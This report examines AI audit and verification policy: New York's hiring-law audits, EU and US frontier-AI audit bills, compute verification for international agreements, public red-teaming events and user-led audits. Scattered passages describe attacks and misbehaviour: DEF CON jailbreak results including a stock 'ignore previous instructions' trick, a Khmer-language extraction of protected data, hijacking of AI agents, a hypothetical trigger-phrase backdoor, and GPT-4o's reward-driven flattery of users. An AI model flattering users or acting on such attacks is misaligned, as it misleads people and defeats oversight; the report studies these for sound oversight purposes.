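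In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers by the vendor RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's own review had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did little proactive enforcement and has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

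The law seems to have failed mainly because employers could decide that it did not apply to them and the city rarely checked. An accredited auditing profession would have fixed neither problem. People who want standards first could still cite the law as an audit requirement that came too early, but auditors had a fixed calculation to perform by the time enforcement began.

The case also gives little support to the idea that requiring audits will create an auditing profession. Eighteen published audits among 391 employers suggest a small market, though some employers may have paid for audits and kept them private. Frontier developers would find it harder to exempt themselves, because the laws written for them mostly define coverage by computing power and revenue. An agency could still fail to check the quality of the audits.

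### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, delayed duties on most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until August 2026, and duties on AI in products that other safety laws already cover until August 2027. The duties are broadly worded. For instance, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to define that in terms an engineer can test. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers.

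The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the duties only when standards or similar guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. In 2026 legislators made those the fixed start dates, so the first group of duties starts 16 months late and the second a year late.

Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the AI Act meant and might have spent heavily on the wrong measures. But the delay also has a drawback, because the Act's high-risk duties for hiring tools will start more than four years after New York began enforcing its audits of such tools in July 2023. New York's law worked badly, but by 2025 officials knew a good deal about why.

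A start date that depends on standards also weakens the incentive to finish them. Companies help write European standards, and those that expect the duties to be expensive gain from delay. Fixed dates reduce this problem, although legislators have shown they will move a date when standards are late.

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, which limits how much the postponement helps outside auditors. Providers of certain biometric systems, however, may assess themselves only if they apply official standards, and must otherwise use an outside auditor. For these systems, a lack of standards gives auditors more work and less guidance.

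### Illinois, California and the White House accord

SB 315 made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' compliance with its safeguards, beginning in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The legislature passed the bill in 2026, so auditors know they will have customers and have more than a year to hire staff. The requirement takes effect whether or not everyone is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI, which will likely pay for such audits, took part in the negotiations and so had a say in the requirements.

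California started with the auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register but does not require any developer to hire one. Registration will identify these auditors to the state and subject them to independence rules before much depends on their work. Few auditors may register, however, if the prospect of reduced liability persuades few developers to buy an audit. Illinois may end up creating demand for auditors registered in California, because the largest developers operate in both states.

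Under the voluntary White House accord, the companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before their deadline for minimum standards, so an auditor hired in December would accept the job before knowing the standards. This order could work if the auditors helped to write demanding standards. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and nobody can enforce the accord in court, so an auditor that asked for stricter standards than the companies wanted would have little support.

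### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for whether auditors or audit requirements should come first is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It provides for two separate audits, one that would start on a fixed schedule and another that would start only once there are auditors to do it.

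| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
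| Deadline for existing developers | One year after the law takes effect | One year after the department first licenses an IVO that has room for a client |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

The bill sets a fixed date for audits of whether a company keeps its promises, and delays audits of whether those promises are adequate. This division makes sense because auditors can already do the first kind, while the second takes much more expertise.

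To pass the harder audit, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. There is no agreed way to weigh these benefits against the risk. The bill has each organisation that wants a licence propose its own tests and methods, rather than writing a method into law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence only if the whole plan was adequate, and would have to revoke it if technology made the methods obsolete.

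Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this arrangement because methods can change without a new law. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, similarly argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than legislators could. This flexibility is a good answer to the fear that an early law will lock in bad tests. But until the field agrees on what counts as adequate, one official, the Under Secretary, would have to decide whether a new method was good enough, though the Under Secretary could consult expert panels.

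The start date could also cause trouble. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of August. If the department then licensed its first IVO on 1 January 2028, very large developers would have to hire one by 1 January 2029. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. Licensing a single small IVO with room for one client would set the deadline for every company, so several developers might compete for one auditor a year later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed and whether they could meet demand, but its reports would not end a shortage.

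### What an IVO could do about a dangerous model

An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would also cover models that a company used only internally. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that plan was enough.

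If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It could not stop a model on its own. Separately, developers would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. This would happen in two stages:

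- A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
- A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to justify the order there. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

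These would be the only powers federal officials could use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, officials worried about a catastrophe would have had to explain the basis for their order against Fable 5 and offer a hearing. But they could perhaps still have used export controls by arguing that they were acting on a different ground, the risk of foreign military use.

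None of this requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether to deploy. The company still makes that decision and, as under Anthropic's framework, could release a model between two of the IVO's reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and the IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had undermined its earlier findings, but neither has to happen before the release.

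The Secretary could block a release by restricting a model still in development, but only if the risk was imminent. If a model had poor safeguards but showed no sign of immediate danger, the IVO could recommend corrections, but nobody could compel the company to make them. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix such faults earlier.

### The bill's prospects

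The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. This power would close much of the gap that worries Fathom. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go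 ahead without him. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The revised federal bill would also let stricter state laws stand. The original would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names Illinois's SB 315 among the bill's targets. If Congress had passed the original in mid-2027, Illinois could not have begun its audits in January 2028, and the first federal compliance audits would not have been due until the middle of that year. Under the revised version, Illinois could keep its January date.

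### Paying and checking the auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. For the compliance audit, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules and require them to disclose their funding sources. These rules would stop a company from buying a good report outright, but the auditor would still want to be hired again, especially when there are only a handful of possible clients.

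Fathom expects the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had recommended adequate corrections and the developer had ignored them. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could operate for years before one exposed it. If the chance of exposure were 2% a year, to use an invented figure, the IVO would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years. In that time it might win clients from stricter rivals because it was easier to satisfy.

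The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might enter the market without this protection, since one claim could ruin them, but it also means that a careless IVO faces little threat except from the department.

The department would therefore have to check the IVOs' work. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a second assessment to verify an IVO's findings, which would catch careless work long before a disaster exposed it, but these assessments require expert staff. CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, has a budget of about $15 million, and a proposal to expand it would provide $100 million. If a basic audit costs $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, $15 million would pay for 25 audits and $100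 million for about 166. CAISI also has to test models and write guidance, so it could afford far fewer.

The bill's fees on developers would cover only the cost of registering them. Congress would have to pay for licensing IVOs and for any repeat assessments the government carried out itself. A legislature that required audits without this funding could repeat New York's experience, where auditors were in business but an agency rarely looked at their work.

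## Whether verification tools must exist before agreements between states

A government can require a company within its borders to hire an auditor, but no authority can require the United States or China to accept an audit. A limit on AI that covered both countries would therefore need their consent, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying.

Suppose two countries would benefit if both slowed the training of powerful models, but each would benefit more by continuing while the other slowed. Each then has a reason to refuse an agreement, or to sign and cheat. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that good verification can break this kind of deadlock, because a country that can detect cheating risks less by signing.

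Verification tools could come first, to make an agreement possible. Governments are unlikely to accept a serious limit if they cannot check that others are complying, and if a crisis made them want one quickly, it would be too late to start years of engineering. Alternatively, states could agree first and fund the tools through the agreement. Few companies will install monitoring devices that no rule requires in their data centres, and states are unlikely to let each other's inspectors in before they have signed anything.

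### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people in the industry want to develop the tools first. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this now.

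The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Someone who opposes any slowdown could therefore have signed, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for one. It is better evidence that people inside the companies think the tools are missing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

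The letter was addressed to Washington, which can fund research but cannot produce a tool that Beijing trusts. China would have to examine any device that American engineers designed for its data centres, and would probably want to help make it. Building the tools first therefore requires some cooperation before an agreement.

### What inspectors would check

If the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power until it had passed certain tests, each would start by declaring its data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing and look for undeclared ones.

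Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre accounts for enough of its computing capacity to show that the remainder is too small for a banned training run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain. That would be too few for a banned run that took 5 million chip-hours, but enough if better training methods cut the requirement to 300,000. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, so they may do 50% more work than a training run strictly needs, and a cheat could hide other work in that margin.

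Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would keep a detailed record with saved copies of the model, and inspectors would re-run a few segments in a data centre that both countries trusted and compare the results with the record. If the operator had falsified 10% of the record, re-running 30 segments chosen at random would expose the fraud about 96% of the time.

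A simpler method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, but a group of about 128 can answer users' questions with only a slow connection to the rest. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code.

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of these and other methods in November 2024. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times include designing and introducing each method. The weaknesses in the table come from their report and from Baker and colleagues.

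| Method | Feasibility | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year | Owners can leave chips out |
| Inspectors who count chips | High | Under 1 year | Countries must admit foreigners to sensitive sites |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | High | 2–4 years | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | New ways of training across scattered chips may defeat them |
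| Sensors for power use and network traffic | High | 1–3 years | Operators can disguise training, perhaps by making it 20% slower |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Needs access to code and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Either side may suspect a hidden back door |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | They cannot reliably tell AI data centres from other buildings |
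| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | High | Under 1 year | Success depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, and they assume political will comparable to that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. But people who want the tools built before agreements hope that the tools will help create that political will. Without it, development would probably take longer than the table suggests.

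Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about some of the hardware. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new security features inside chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside a chip, and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. Both reports judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, though Harack and colleagues think they could after five years of serious effort.

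Access can make up for some of the missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code running on a chip does not need a sophisticated sensor to guess what the chip is doing. Countries that trusted each other with such access could therefore sign an agreement early and begin with registers, inspections and interviews. Countries that allow less access would rely more on tools that do not yet exist.

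### Hidden chips and small experiments

These checks on declared chips are useless against a data centre that inspectors do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training becomes more efficient.

Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of the world's total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably find more.

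New chips are much easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only when an agreement began. This is a good reason to start a register early, since every month without one adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

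Limits on research would be harder to verify than limits on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to produce around half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, so his 28 possible measures rely heavily on people. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and full-time auditors inside AI companies. These auditors would have more authority than the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI.

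### Three arms-control cases

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Member states began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

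This is the best case for building tools first, because an agreement without verification neither stopped a major power from cheating nor led to verification later. But better technology might not have been enough, since the United States also objected to what inspectors might see. The treaty still has some value because it made biological weapons illegitimate and gave other countries grounds to complain. A ban on some kinds of AI research could face a similar problem, since small laboratories and small groups of chips are easy to hide.

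Nuclear safeguards give more support to agreeing first. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also run a secret programme to enrich uranium. In 1997 the agency approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must provide more information, let inspectors visit more places, and allow them to take environmental samples.

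The agency could improve its methods because it already had inspectors, members and a legal basis for its work. But it took a war to expose the programme, and states needed six more years to agree on the new rules, which still bind only the countries that accept them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while the pace of AI leaves less time. If states took six years to correct the first serious failure of an AI agreement, the models it was written for would be long out of date.

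*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) treats the IAEA's verification methods as a possible guide for AI. Some of them would not transfer well. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors collect with a cloth, but training a model leaves no comparable residue. Data centres give off heat and use a lot of power, but so do many other buildings.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 specified countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The countries that signed it nevertheless built a worldwide network of about 300 stations to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

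Both sides can cite this case. Countries built and ran verification tools without a binding agreement, and scientists had been working together on seismic monitoring since 1976, two decades before the treaty. But most of the network was built after countries had signed, and the signatories paid for it. Verification tools can remove one reason for refusing an agreement, but a country may have others. After thirty years of monitoring, the treaty is still not in force, and no country can demand an on-site inspection until it is.

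The network can also detect an underground explosion without the consent of the government responsible, because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries. Most AI monitoring does need the consent of the country under inspection, because nobody can tell from abroad whether a data centre is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. An AI monitoring network therefore could not grow very far without at least a partial agreement.

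The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for developing verification tools first. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make it possible. Inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that such checks relied on physical measurements, which trained experts could confirm against an objective standard. No measurement of a model yet shows conclusively whether it is dangerous. An early agreement would therefore do better to limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and computing power, even though these are only a rough guide to danger.

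### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started with a much smaller agreement. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments planned the next exchange for November, according to their statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

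In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had been established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful groundwork, because they would need common tests before either could verify that the other's models had passed. But these announcements don't limit what either country may build or let the other inspect it.

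Even the incident channel depends on domestic institutions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires such reports, but the federal bill to require them nationally has not passed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

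If he is right, a treaty limiting AI will not come soon, and governments will have to develop the tools for other purposes first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing them by using them to enforce US export controls. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 km from it. Even without a treaty, the United States has reason to want this method, because it would help catch smugglers. China might be slow to trust a tool its rival developed to enforce restrictions against it, but the trial would at least show whether the method works.

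When the two countries are ready to negotiate, they could reduce the risk of signing before verification tools are ready by making the agreement easy to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An AI agreement could be much shorter, and could lapse if the promised tools were not working by a set date.

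### Secrets and unwanted controls

Verification could expose the inspected country's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that if governments ever need international checks, model weights and training code may be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. An inspector who reads the code might remember a valuable idea, and a monitoring device might also be used to spy.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that computers can now do much of the checking without showing anyone the data. UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a system in which the parties inspect a piece of code, run it on one another's private data and see only the result. It relies on confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States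 or China.

To protect state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would guard. While a country trained a model, its equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The country would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where the codes would prove that nobody had altered it. The other country could then run its own secret tests, and only the results would leave the building. Nobody has built such a centre, so for now the objection is strong against checks on military AI and weaker against checks on commercial models.

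Another objection is that governments will use verification tools once they have them, including for controls that nobody would have proposed otherwise. This is partly right, since many researchers who want verification hope it will lead to agreements. Baker and colleagues reply that governments without good tools may impose cruder controls. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones. If it could verify how buyers used the chips, it might be able to allow more exports.

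That reply will not satisfy someone who fears the tools themselves. Some proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten would let an authority switch chips off remotely. Scher's list includes lie detectors and software that monitors employees, though he accepts that some of his measures may prove undesirable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Governments could also begin with tools that only measure. For example, a power meter can show that a data centre is busier than its owner claims, but it can't be used to shut the centre down.

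## Testing by large numbers of users and volunteers

Professional auditors are scarce, but hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and some notice when something goes wrong. At public red-teaming events, volunteers try to make a model misbehave. Bounty programmes pay people for the faults they report. In a user-led audit, users notice something odd, compare their results and publicise them, usually without the company's help. Incident reports record harm that has already happened, so others can look for a pattern.

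*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. In each, lawyers submitted court briefs citing cases that a language model had made up. Several such incidents suggest that lawyers misjudge how reliable these tools are, though a single one could be bad luck. The database can't show how common the problem is, because nobody counts the lawyers who used a model without trouble.

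### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations. An auditor who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>). If a million people each have one conversation with the model every day, the fault will appear about ten times a day, and the chance that it appears at least once on a given day is over 99.99%.

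Users who encounter the fault also have to report it. If they report one case in 100, the developer can expect a report about every ten days. The chance of a report on any given day is about 9.5%, the same as the auditor's chance of finding the fault. Over 30 days it rises to about 95%, but by then about 300 people will have encountered the fault.

The auditor could also reach a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once by using software to run 300,000 conversations. Making those conversations resemble what people really ask is harder, and so is recognising the fault among 300,000 answers.

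These figures assume that faults and reports occur independently, that every conversation carries the same risk, and that every user who encounters the fault is equally likely to report it. Real faults often cluster. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, describes a test in which participants tried to get a model to reveal protected information. In English they needed 58 techniques and more than an hour, while in Khmer one simple question worked at once. An audit in English would have missed that weakness however long it lasted. Reports cluster too, because people start looking for a fault once someone has posted about it.

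Users are best at finding faults that are common and visible in a single answer, and much worse at finding faults that someone has hidden. If an intruder had trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contained a certain 12-word phrase, a million people could use the model for a year without typing that phrase. An auditor with access to the training data would have a better chance of finding it.

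### Hackers at DEF CON

A large early experiment took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House article, called it the first public red-teaming event for leading companies' language models. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supplied models (Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Each participant had fifty minutes (CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*) and could choose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number.

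The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and the judges accepted 2,702 (42%).

ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for getting a model to produce faulty mathematics but only 20% for getting one to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions with a false premise worked much better. When one contestant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the model described the country's large reserves of iron ore. Ordinary users can ask such questions by accident, so this weakness was probably more useful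 to find than another clever attack.

The acceptance rates don't measure how often the models fail, because participants chose which conversations to submit. They also don't show which model was safest. According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the companies, some of which had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied systems with extra safety layers. A regulator therefore could not have used the results to approve or reject any of the models.

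The event was also small for finding rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations has only about a 16% chance of appearing in 17,469 of them. Hackers looking for faults should do better than that, but the organisers thought such data was good for finding systemic harms, not unlikely ones.

In 2024 the organisers asked for more than single failures. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* said single failures could show testers where to look but were not a proper evaluation. According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. To win $500, a hacker had to show that the model systematically failed to do what its documentation claimed. The judges also offered $50 for interesting single prompts, but they stopped paying it for jailbreaks after the first day because hackers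 could mass-produce them.

The judges had to review each report like a small scientific paper. While doing so, they found that the model's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it told the model to try again and refuse, instead of blocking the answer. The hackers' reports showed that harmful answers were getting through, but the hackers could not see this setting, so people with inside access had to find the cause.

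In a more recent contest, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that they succeeded at least once against every model. A rule requiring a model to resist every attack in such a contest before release would have blocked all 13.

### Two audits that began on Twitter

On 18 September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping had kept his face in a photograph and cut out a Black colleague's. Other users began running tests. They placed Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, then swapped them, and the preview showed McConnell either way. Swapping the faces ruled out the possibility that the software tended to keep one end of the picture regardless of who was there.

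Li, Kingsley and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the case for *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). Most participants posted only once, and activity peaked three days after Madland's post. Twitter apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the cropping algorithm. It also published the code and held a competition to find other biases in it.

Complaints about Portrait AI, an app that turned photographs into 18th-century paintings, achieved much less. From May 2020, users pointed out that it made people of colour look white. The developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the fault when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. They found that tweets that spread the news or expressed anger seemed especially important in getting a response. A company may therefore fix one fault because it is embarrassing and leave a more serious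 one unfixed because it affects people with few followers.

The Apple Card case shows that users can prompt an investigation without inside data. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

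The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the issuing bank's data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants and had the bank explain its decisions about the people who had complained. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published in March 2021, concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The report did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

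Couples comparing their credit limits could not have separated the effect of sex from that of credit history, but the regulator might never have investigated without their complaints. Its audit did not convince the journalist Liz O'Sullivan, whom Li and colleagues quote. She thought the regulator's method fell far short of modern standards and had no doubt that the algorithm discriminated.

### Helping non-experts to audit

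Better tools can make users' reports more useful. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 university students look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their tool let students compare images from two prompts side by side, see what others had tested, and explain in a structured report who might be harmed. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of Pakistani people until comparing them with images of Indian people, which were of much better quality.

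The students filed 164 reports, and 84 crowd workers checked them. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter considered an image harmful. Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry thought the reports would help them, though they were not using the tool on their own products.

Having many testers did not ensure variety. Of the tags students used to name the affected group, 37% were about race and 32% about gender, and nobody explored some combinations, such as education and disability. Checking by majority vote could narrow the results further. In a few cases, most crowd workers could not see a harm that the researchers understood, possibly because few of them belonged to the affected group.

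University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops in which 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents audited two systems. One predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment within a year. The other, a prototype, analyses young children's speech to assess their bonds with caregivers. The participants noticed problems that the developers did not seem to have considered, but found it daunting to decide how to measure these problems. They also disliked having to choose between "pass" and "fail", and wanted an option for results that fitted neither.

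The workshop study had only seventeen participants, too few to show how much non-experts usually find. But it is relevant to when audits should happen, because people can often foresee how a system might harm them before anyone deploys it. The participants wanted a role from the design stage onward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's checks, but within days of its release it proved too flattering in public use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

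Automated tests of the updated model looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

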